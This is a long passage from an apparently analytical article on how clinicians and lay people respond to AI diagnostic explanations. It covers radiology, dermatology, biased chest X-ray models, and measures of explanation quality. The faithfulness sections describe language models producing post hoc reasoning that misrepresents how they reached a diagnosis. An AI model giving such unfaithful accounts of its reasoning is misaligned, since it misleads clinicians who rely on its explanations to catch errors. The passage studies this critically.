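The experiment measured diagnostic accuracy and only partly tested clinicians' understanding. How often radiologists' answers matched wrong advice is some evidence of whether they could recognise a mistake, but nobody changed a detail of a case, such as removing the liver masses, and asked the radiologists what GPT-4 would then conclude.

Radiologists found the advice about equally helpful in every group that received it, although their accuracy differed between groups. A study that only asked them how useful the explanations were, as many studies do, would have missed the main result.

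GPT-4 alone did better on the 20 questions than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. It would be unwise to leave radiologists out of hospital diagnosis on this basis, because real patients don't arrive as 55-word summaries with the relevant image already chosen. The quiz has also been public for years. To check whether GPT-4 had memorised the cases, the team cut the descriptions short and asked it to continue them. The continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised the text, but it could still have learned some of the answers from elsewhere. This problem affects the comparisons between formats less than the comparisons with the control group.

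The dropouts are a smaller worry. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, leaving groups of 23 to 30. If one format led more of the less patient radiologists to drop out than another, the groups would be less comparable.

The GPT-4 version in the experiment dates from early 2024, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind. With a current model, doctors would have fewer wrong answers to catch but might become less watchful. Spitzer and colleagues think the ranked list could become more suitable as models improve, since trusting the first entry does little harm if it is nearly always right.

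### Why reasoning can help without being faithful

Language models write their text in order, and each word depends on the words before it. In the chain-of-thought about the woman with melanoma, GPT-4 gave the diagnosis first and the six reasons after it, so those reasons can't have produced the diagnosis. They are closer to a post hoc explanation than to a record of reasoning.

Radiologists can still use the explanation because they can judge whether liver masses and a long-blind eye point to melanoma without knowing how GPT-4 arrived at the idea. One of the six reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation". Surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, but the case description doesn't include what the tissue showed, so a careful radiologist can see that nothing has been confirmed.

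Sim and Chen's review unintentionally provides another example. It illustrates deduction with a patient who has raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea, and whose CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling. It concludes that the patient does not have a brain aneurysm. This doesn't follow, because an aneurysm that hasn't burst need not bleed. A doctor can reject the reasoning without knowing who or what wrote it, but would have much less to object to if given only the conclusion "no aneurysm".

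Written steps may also make checking easier. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises a theory by Vasconcelos and others that people accept AI advice unchecked when checking takes more effort than the risk of a mistake seems to justify. Steps that a radiologist can compare with the scan in a few seconds reduce that effort, but readers need enough medical knowledge to make the comparison. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports an experiment on skin disease in which non-experts tended to trust wrong advice from a language model, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes.

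Faithfulness matters more when the doctor wants to know how the model will behave with the next patient. Suppose a model has learned to associate melanoma with a small marker that one eye clinic prints on its scans. For a patient from that clinic, it diagnoses melanoma and lists sound medical reasons, which the radiologist checks and approves. It then misses melanoma in a patient from another clinic, an error the radiologist could not have predicted from the first explanation. One way to test for this is to add or remove only the marker. If the diagnosis changes and the reasons never mention the marker, the explanation is unfaithful. Passing the test does not prove that the explanation is faithful, because the model might depend on something else that nobody thought to change.

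Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, in which case they give little help in verifying its reasoning. This does not fit well with their claim that the chain-of-thought worked because it made the reasoning transparent. A safer conclusion is that it gave radiologists an argument to examine.

Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so the text can influence the answer. This makes it more informative than a justification added afterwards, but it may still be incomplete. Sim and Chen describe a common training method in which people rank a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method rewards plausible reasoning, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A rule engine's trace, by contrast, lists the rules the engine applied.

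### Marks on brain scans

An explanation can also be a mark on an image that shows the doctor where to look. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment. Every participant read each scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was right about 80% of the scans.

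When the AI was right and its prediction came with marks, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For a reader who would otherwise get 80% of scans right (an invented figure), that means about 88%. This result combines the benefits of the prediction and the marks, and it excludes scans the AI got wrong. Gaube and colleagues also report that the marks made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. The marks did not save a significant amount of time, perhaps because readers still had to check them.

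Both accounts emphasise that readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because correct predictions outnumbered wrong ones. With 40 correct and 10 wrong, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct predictions makes four mistakes, while one who accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes three. Under-reliance can therefore cause more errors even among readers who are poor at spotting wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with over 300 medical professionals and tasks from knee scans to heart tracings, also found that rejecting good advice was more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice.

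The same calculation gives a different result for Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists. With the ranked list, the average radiologist repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice in roughly five of the 20 cases and rejected a correct one in about two. With the chain-of-thought, the average radiologist made each kind of mistake in about one case. Warning doctors against too little trust, which would be good advice for the brain scans, would therefore be bad advice for the ranked lists.

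Hospitals might reduce over-reliance by having doctors read a scan before they see the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends this, along with writing down the first impression, in its coverage of a breast-imaging study in which AI errors misled readers. But reading first could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which diagnostic suggestions made family doctors more accurate if given before the doctors had formed a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. Doctors also decided first in the simulations in *Calibrating Reliance*, and AI advice raised their accuracy by only two points. Spitzer and colleagues did not vary the timing, so it is unclear how much the chain-of-thought would help doctors who had already read the scan without it.

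## Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease with AI explanations

Radiologists can check an explanation of a scan because they know what the disease looks like, but people who photograph a mole and ask an AI system about it usually can't check the explanation they get. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran separate experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians for *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The physicians gained least from a language model's explanation, which seems to contradict the radiology experiment.

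### Four kinds of help

The lay people looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). Beforehand, they studied the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours.

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition, with no information about the patient's age, symptoms or history. They then typed up to three diagnoses in order. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma that affects the skin. The rest came from a pool of 30 other common conditions.

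Each participant judged 12 images. The diagnoses they received as advice came from image classifiers that the team had trained. The team chose the images so that the classifier was wrong on exactly two of the 12 for each lay person, and on about two or three of the 12 for each physician. It then assigned participants at random to one of four kinds of help:

- Prediction alone gave the classifier's diagnosis and how confident the classifier was.
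- A heat map highlighted the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the prediction.
- Similar images were three photographs from the training data with the same diagnosis as the prediction. Two matched the patient's skin tone and one did not.
- Text was a few bullet points from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

The classifier made the diagnosis. GPT-4V then received the photograph and that diagnosis, right or wrong, with instructions to explain it. The language model in NEURON received SHAP values from the model it was explaining, but GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its text could match the classifier's reasons only by chance. For lay readers, the instructions also told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule and skip any criterion without visual evidence. The text therefore listed only signs in favour of the diagnosis, using the checklist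 that the readers had just learned.

### Lay people followed the text either way

Lay people judged 69.7% of the images correctly without help and 75.8% with help. The next table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away.

| Help | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
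| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The gap between the two cases was 34.5 points with the text and 23.2 with the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). Neither the larger gain nor the larger loss is significant by itself, so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the text made people follow the classifier more.

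Xu and colleagues call the text a "double-edged sword", but it did rather well on average accuracy. If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, the text would help more than the prediction alone until the classifier's accuracy fell to about 58%, and by then all four kinds of help would be doing more harm than good. The stronger objection to the text is that average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whereas a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary appointment. Almost all the improvement came from nevi (harmless moles), where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is well within chance.

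Poor explanations persuaded people too. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness, with only moderate agreement. When the classifier was right, even poor text explanations raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images.

In one case the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text noted that the mole's two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented such signs and more often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader could not tell how little these features proved. Such explanations are harder to guard against than hallucinations, because a reader who checks the photograph may well find the feature.

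The AI help raised lay people's confidence by only about 1.5 points on average. But when the classifier was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less closely with the text than with the other kinds of help. Zewe reports that users helped by a language model were more confident in their wrong answers.

### Physicians gained least from the text

Physicians working without help put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the images, compared with about a third when they had help. The gains below are again in percentage points.

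| Help | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that physicians did best with the prediction alone, which is true of their first diagnosis. When any of their three diagnoses could count as correct, they did best with the heat map. Physicians did 8.1 points worse with the text than with the prediction alone, but this difference is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The experiment had about 19 physicians for each combination of help and order, too few to measure such differences well. The safest conclusion is that none of the explanations clearly improved on the prediction alone.

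When the classifier was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points with any kind of help. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the bad advice. They may have, but this result can't show it, because only about one in nine physicians started with the right diagnosis and could do worse. A physician who would have been wrong anyway scores zero whether or not they copy the classifier's mistake. Lay people started at about 70%, so the mistakes they copied were much more likely to lower their scores. Counting how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the classifier's wrong one would be more informative.

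Physicians also seemed reluctant to follow the classifier. It was right about 79% of the time, yet physicians who had its advice put the right diagnosis first only a third of the time. The gain from the advice was about twice as large when all three of their diagnoses counted, which suggests that many kept their own diagnosis first and added the classifier's below it. That habit would protect them from bad advice but also waste a lot of good advice, as happened with the brain scans.

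Better evidence that training helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students followed the classifier more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got images right only when the classifier did. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and it was lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

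This is a rough measure of deference, though. A physician who ignored the classifier and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have a 69% to 78% chance of misdiagnosing all of the two or three images the classifier got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential.

The definition also weakens the finding that deferential lay people were worse at the task to begin with (65.8% right without help, against 72.5% for the others). Anyone who correctly diagnosed one of the two images the classifier got wrong counts as non-deferential, and will often have diagnosed that image correctly before seeing the advice. One image out of 12 is 8.3 percentage points, more than the 6.7-point gap between the groups.

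Physicians' confidence rose significantly with only two kinds of help, by 2.8 points with the heat map and 3.5 with the text. Among physicians who read the text, those who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). This held even when the classifier was wrong, whereas the other kinds of help weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. That link could be more valuable than a few points of accuracy, because physicians whose confidence is a good guide know when to send a patient to a dermatologist. The finding needs repeating in a larger group, since the correlation is based on a few dozen physicians at most.

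(The team's regressions for physicians include an age group of "under 18". At least one person in the physician group therefore either gave a wrong age or wasn't a physician.)

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the classifier's answer. Some diagnosed each image on their own, then saw the answer and could change their diagnosis. The others diagnosed each image with the answer shown, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the answer hidden.

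Deciding first made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people who decided first scored 0.5 points higher (with an interval from −1.7 to 2.6), so any effect on them must be small. Physicians who decided first scored 2.0 points lower, with a wider interval from −9.1 to 5.0, so a substantial loss is possible.

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The main evidence is that the share of deferential participants was higher when the AI came first, by 8.4 percentage points on average among lay people and by 19 among physicians who read the text. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with about 19 physicians in a group, the difference among physicians amounts to three or four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that text shown first produced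 "particularly strong deference" among physicians. Xu may be right, since people often stick close to the first answer they see, but this experiment is weak evidence for the claim.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their results suggest that this has little downside, at least for lay people, but don't show that it prevents mistakes. The trial with family doctors had raised the worry that suggestions hardly help once doctors have formed a first idea. In the skin experiment, however, physicians who had already made a diagnosis still gained 21.5 points from the advice, perhaps because they knew their first ideas were mostly guesses and gave them up more easily. A radiologist who had settled on a diagnosis might be harder to persuade.

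### Why the radiologists gained more from explanations

The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did 7.2 points better with a chain-of-thought than with a short answer, while the primary care physicians did 8.1 points worse with the text than with the prediction alone. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because their intervals overlap and a true benefit of two or three points would fit both.

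If the difference is real, the explainer is the most likely reason. Part of the radiologists' gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4's diagnoses also improved with the chain-of-thought. The skin experiments are a cleaner test of explanations because the AI's diagnosis was the same whatever form the help took. The chain-of-thought was also long, whereas GPT-4V was told to be "as concise and short as possible".

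The task may have mattered too. A radiology case came with a short history as well as scans, so an explanation could connect facts that the reader had not put together. The skin cases were single photographs, so an explanation could only describe what the physician could already see. A physician who can't tell pityriasis rosea from eczema won't learn much from bullet points saying that the patches are scaly.

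Expertise probably matters in a related way. The radiologists were reading the kind of images they read at work, while the primary care physicians were working outside their specialty and had an average of six years in practice, about half the radiologists' experience. Xu and colleagues argue that experts check an explanation against what they know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. Physicians who get one skin image in nine right are somewhere in between, since they know enough to doubt an explanation but often not enough to confirm a good one.

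Studies of specialists give this idea only modest support. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% with explanations added. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. So even specialists working in their own field may gain only about one to three percentage points from an explanation once they have the prediction.

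The error rate probably does not explain the difference, because the skin classifier was right about as often on the physicians' images as GPT-4 was on the radiology cases with the chain-of-thought or the short answer. The errors' effects were easier to see among the radiologists, who often lost a point they could have earned when they copied a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4. Most of the primary care physicians would not have earned the point anyway.

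An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving radiologists and primary care physicians the same cases, with the diagnoses fixed in advance and the reasons short, long or missing.

### A biased model whose heat maps showed the bias

The skin classifiers made scattered mistakes. An AI model can also be wrong systematically, as the Pittsburgh models would have been about asthma, and a good explanation should reveal this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations do so in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

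In one study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

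Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that the ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by about nine with heat maps, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by at most a couple of points, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that they did not protect clinicians from the bias.

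According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw that a diagnosis of a lung condition depended on the bones could have rejected it, but clinicians either didn't notice or didn't know what a bright patch over a bone meant. GPT-4V's text about moles had nearly the opposite problem. It was easy to follow but had nothing to do with how the classifier worked, so it couldn't reveal the classifier's faults.

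A written warning such as "this prediction depends mainly on bone density" might have worked better. A symbolic component could supply one if it kept a list of features that should not influence each diagnosis, but somebody would have to think of putting bone density on the list beforehand. The experiment is also fairly old, and clinicians who now use AI every day might read a heat map differently.

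### A wrong label that physicians could have corrected

Doctors also find out what happens to their patients, which could expose a bad model even when its explanations don't. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that gave 223 physicians a chance to detect such a model from patient outcomes.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive", and the label was the only information about each patient. The physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Patients in both groups recovered at the same rate, so the labels were no help in predicting recovery.

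In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
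| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The label changed what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards. When the drug worked, many "lowly sensitive" patients didn't get a treatment that would have helped them. When it didn't work, physicians still gave it to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated it as fairly effective. One experiment also measured physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, and neither made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

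In both experiments, physicians' ratings for the "highly sensitive" group are close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Physicians may have been reporting how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug had added. This is the same gap between association and intervention as in the asthma example. Their treatment choices also made the drug's effect harder to judge. When the drug worked, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw only about three recover or not without it.

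The physicians had less excuse for misjudging the useless drug. On average they treated about 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients, of whom roughly 8 would have recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom roughly 13 would have recovered. These recovery rates are nearly the same, yet the physicians rated the drug at 47.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may have been reasonable. The disease was fictional, so physicians had no prior knowledge to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the system had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the treatment decisions than for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also lacked a group with labels from a human expert and a group with no labels, so they can't show that physicians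 trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a colleague or a textbook.

These physicians received no explanation of the labels, so we don't know whether one would have helped. A reason that sounded medical could have made the label even harder to give up, while the rule behind it might have given them something to test against the recoveries. A simpler remedy is to tell users how often a system fails. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong, participants made mistakes on 13% of the images in the first phase if they had been told that the system was wrong 20% of the time, 20% if they had been told that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% if they had been told nothing. The first two groups had received the same information in different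 words. The warning did not seem to make people reject good advice.

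## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Whether explanations seem to help doctors depends partly on how researchers measure their quality. Xu and colleagues looked at the effect on people's diagnoses, the NEURON team had a language model grade its narratives, and the researchers in Pavia asked doctors which explanation they liked best. Developers can also compute a score from the model itself, without any readers. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so calling it "good" means little without naming the measure.

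| Measure | What it can show | How a bad explanation can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity score computed on the model | Whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour | It matches the outputs for different reasons |
| LLM judge | Whether the text is clear and agrees with the patient's documents | It is fluent or long |
| Readers' ratings | Whether people find it clear and want it | Readers can't see what the model did |
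| Tests of readers | Whether people can predict the system and catch its mistakes | Readers get the answers from their own medical knowledge |

### Scores computed on the model

The simplest fidelity score is the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same output as the model. Doctor XAI's 0.89 and the 98.2% for the rules extracted from the X-ray network are both scores of this kind. Software can calculate them for thousands of patients without taking up any clinician's time, but they depend heavily on how often the model gives each answer. If a network flags 10 of 100 ward patients as likely to get worse, a rule that predicts nobody will get worse agrees with the network on the other 90. Its fidelity is 0.90, although it explains nothing. Scoring the flagged patients separately reveals the problem, because the rule matches the network on none of the 10.

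Other scores measure how much the model's prediction changes when an input is changed. If an explanation gives lactate as the main reason for a high predicted risk, replacing the patient's lactate with a typical value should lower that risk a lot. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than counting agreement does, but it can also mislead. Urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail, so changing only one may barely affect the prediction, because the other still carries the information. Both then look unimportant. The change may also produce a patient who could not exist, and the model's prediction for such a patient is of little use.

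*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of language models on clinical cases, distinguishes whether the facts cited in an explanation support the model's answer from whether the model can name a realistic change to the patient that would make a different answer more appropriate. A model that listed sound reasons for pneumonia but proposed that only a different age would change the diagnosis would pass the first test and fail the second. Passing the first test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because facts can support an answer without having produced it.

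A high fidelity score also says nothing about the medicine, as the asthma pattern in the Pittsburgh models showed.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can check things that a fidelity score doesn't measure, such as whether an explanation misquotes the patient's records. *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025) describes xHAIM, which predicts outcomes for intensive care patients and uses a language model to write an explanation that cites numbered documents in the patient's record. The judge is prompted first to list every fault it can find in the explanation, then to score the explanation from 1 to 5 using that list as a checklist. The team compared the judge with two human annotators on 50 explanations for each task.

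| Average mark out of 5 | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, factual accuracy | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Pleural effusion, overall quality | 3.84 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| Death within 48 hours, factual accuracy | 3.64 | 3.70 | 3.36 |
| Death within 48 hours, overall quality | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

Petridis and colleagues conclude that the judge aligns strongly with people. The average marks are fairly close, but averages can match even when the marks for individual explanations differ, as Yeo and colleagues found with their four clinicians.

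More worryingly, both annotators and the judge found the explanations of death risk less accurate than those of pleural effusion, yet none of them gave the death-risk explanations a lower mark for overall quality. The same thing happened when the judge marked 1,000 explanations. The mark for factual accuracy fell from 4.14 for effusion to 3.48 for death, while the overall mark stayed at about 3.85. Human readers and language models both seem to give explanations good overall marks even when they rate them as less accurate.

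None of these marks measures faithfulness. One of xHAIM's explanations states that the model "likely weighed" a patient's improving lungs more heavily than serious heart disease. The judge can look up the improvement in the X-ray report, but it cannot check what the model weighed.

Lukassen and colleagues note that, besides preferring long answers, LLM judges tend to favour answers in certain positions and answers written by their own family of models. In their experiments on electricity forecasts, they limited the effects of length and family by capping the narratives at 200 words and having two models judge both their own and each other's text. They also recorded the judges' confidence. On the first task, average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 with the basic data, 3.81 with SHAP values and accuracy statistics, and 3.92 with a narrative as well, while accuracy hardly changed. The increase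 from 3.81 to 3.92 is too small to count as evidence on its own, but a separate experiment with empty filler text led the team to conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content.

### The System Causability Scale

Most studies with clinicians judge explanations by asking the clinicians what they think of them. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) proposed the System Causability Scale as a standard way to do this. They define causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a particular setting. In their terms, a heat map that correctly marks the pixels behind a prediction would be explainable, but it would have little causability if the doctor could not connect those pixels to a disease.

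The user marks ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the marks divided by 50:

SCS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 50

For example, a doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham Risk Tool. The tool estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, smoking, blood pressure and whether the blood pressure is being treated.

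| Statement, in short | Mark |
|---|---|
| 1. The data included all the known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5. The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
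| 7. I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8. Most people would learn to understand them very quickly | 3 |
| 9. I did not need more references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. The explanations arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 |
| Total | 43 |

This doctor's score is 43/50, or 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, not 0, and someone who is neutral about everything scores 0.60. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this doctor's score would be 33/40, or about 0.83.

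The score of 5 for causality is odd. For the same blood pressure, the Framingham tool gives a higher risk to a patient who takes treatment than to one who doesn't. That makes sense for prediction, since treated patients have often had high pressure for years, but a reader who took it causally would conclude that treatment does harm. Norepinephrine shows the same pattern in NEURON's data. The doctor surely knew that this causal reading was wrong, in which case the score partly reflects prior knowledge, and the scale can't separate that from what the explanation added.

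The wording of the causability scale also lets someone score well by agreeing with every statement. Holzinger and colleagues adapted the scale from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about software that John Brooke devised in 1986. Brooke alternated favourable statements ("easy to use") with unfavourable ones ("unnecessarily complex"), so someone who ticks "agree" for every item scores 50 out of 100. Every statement on the causability scale is favourable, so the same answers score 0.80 out of 1.

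Holzinger and colleagues point out that the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" may not equal the gap between "neutral" and "agree", which makes adding up the ratings questionable.

One doctor's rating of one tool illustrates the scale but doesn't validate it. In 2020 the team wrote that an evaluation study in medicine was under way. The older usability scale is an example of what validation involves. Analysis of two separate sets of responses found that eight of its items measure how usable a product is and two measure how easy it is to learn, and years of use have shown that a score above 68 is better than average. Without comparable figures for the new scale, nobody can tell whether the doctor's score of 0.86 is high for a medical explanation. The most important check would be whether doctors who give high scores can also predict what the system will do.

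### How a false explanation can beat a true one

Suppose a hospital's software predicts sepsis mainly from the hour at which a doctor ordered a lactate test and hardly uses the result. The hour is predictive because doctors order tests at three in the morning only for patients who worry them. A language model, given the prediction and the patient's chart, writes that the raised lactate and falling blood pressure suggest that the tissues are short of oxygen. This explanation is medically sound but misrepresents how the software made its prediction.

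A doctor might give it 5 for everything except changing the level of detail (3) and references (4), which makes 47 marks and a score of 0.94. A true explanation would tell the doctor that the software relied on the time of the order. It might get 1 for causality, 1 for fitting existing knowledge, 2 for causal factors, 2 for references and 25 for the other six statements. That is 31 marks, or 0.62. (All these figures are invented.)

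The doctor rated both explanations fairly, since the false one is clearer and fits medical knowledge better. But the doctor could learn only from the true one that the software will miss a patient whose test was ordered at noon. The scale has no statement about whether the explanation describes what the software did, and adding one wouldn't help, because the doctor has no way to know.

Ratings of trust have a similar weakness. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 scenarios about clinical AI. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, about six times the effect of the system's stated accuracy (0.10). A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement within the team (0.64) had similarly large effects. The sixfold ratio is only a rough guide, because it depends on how far apart the stated accuracies were.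 Still, if explainability raises trust much more than stated accuracy does, polished but false explanations would probably raise it too.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful for learning what people want from an explanation, which software can't compute. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a scenario study in which physicians and patient proxies, people standing in for patients, rated several kinds of explanation. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, while the patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones.

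For a patient with heart failure, a causal explanation might be that the failing heart raised the level of the hormone BNP. A mechanistic explanation would add that the heart's stretched walls release BNP. A counterfactual explanation might be that the software would have put the probability of heart failure at 8% instead of 82% if BNP had been normal. Patients might understandably prefer the counterfactual, because it seems to tell them what would have to change. But it could mislead them, because BNP, like troponin in the chest pain score, is only a sign of the disease. A satisfaction rating can show that patients like an explanation, but not whether they have misunderstood it.

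A larger set of details is available for a similar study with hospital staff. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. A neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions had flagged five patients as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The patients were synthetic, made by altering real records. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order:

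- An attribution listed the measurements that had raised the risk most, as SHAP does.
- A counterfactual showed changes that would bring the patient below the alarm threshold, such as a slower heart rate and higher blood pressure.
- A rule gave conditions that were enough to keep the patient above the threshold, such as a heart rate over 92 together with three other readings.

The clinicians rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it. All three kinds increased both, and attributions scored highest on every measure. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several kinds together.

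Attributions had an advantage, though, because they displayed more measurements. They showed their own top five plus any that appeared in the other two explanations, an average of 5.6 against 3.8 for each of the others. The patients were also designed to look high-risk, so clinicians had no bad predictions to catch. The study measured understanding by whether clinicians agreed that they understood. If Brown and colleagues had asked them what the network would do after the heart rate fell, counterfactuals might have scored best, because they contain that information.

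As its one measure of behaviour, the study asked clinicians to rank the five most important signs of risk before seeing any explanation and let them change the ranking after each one. The explanations changed the rankings, which shows that clinicians took notice of them, but not whether the new rankings were better.

### Predicting a changed case

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test whether people understand a model. In forward simulation, a person sees a case and its explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the case, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. Counterfactual simulation is a better test of understanding because an explanation often reveals the output it explains.

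The heart failure network described earlier shows how this could work with doctors.

1. A doctor sees a breathless patient with swollen ankles and raised BNP, the network's answer (82%) and the explanation.
2. The researcher removes the explanation, changes one finding and asks for the new answer. With normal BNP it is 8%. With BNP still raised but no swelling, it is 43%. A doctor who has understood the explanation should know that BNP matters more.
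3. The researcher mixes in changes that make no difference, such as correcting the creatinine value in the gallbladder case, where one failing organ was enough for the severe grade. Otherwise people could do well by always predicting a change.
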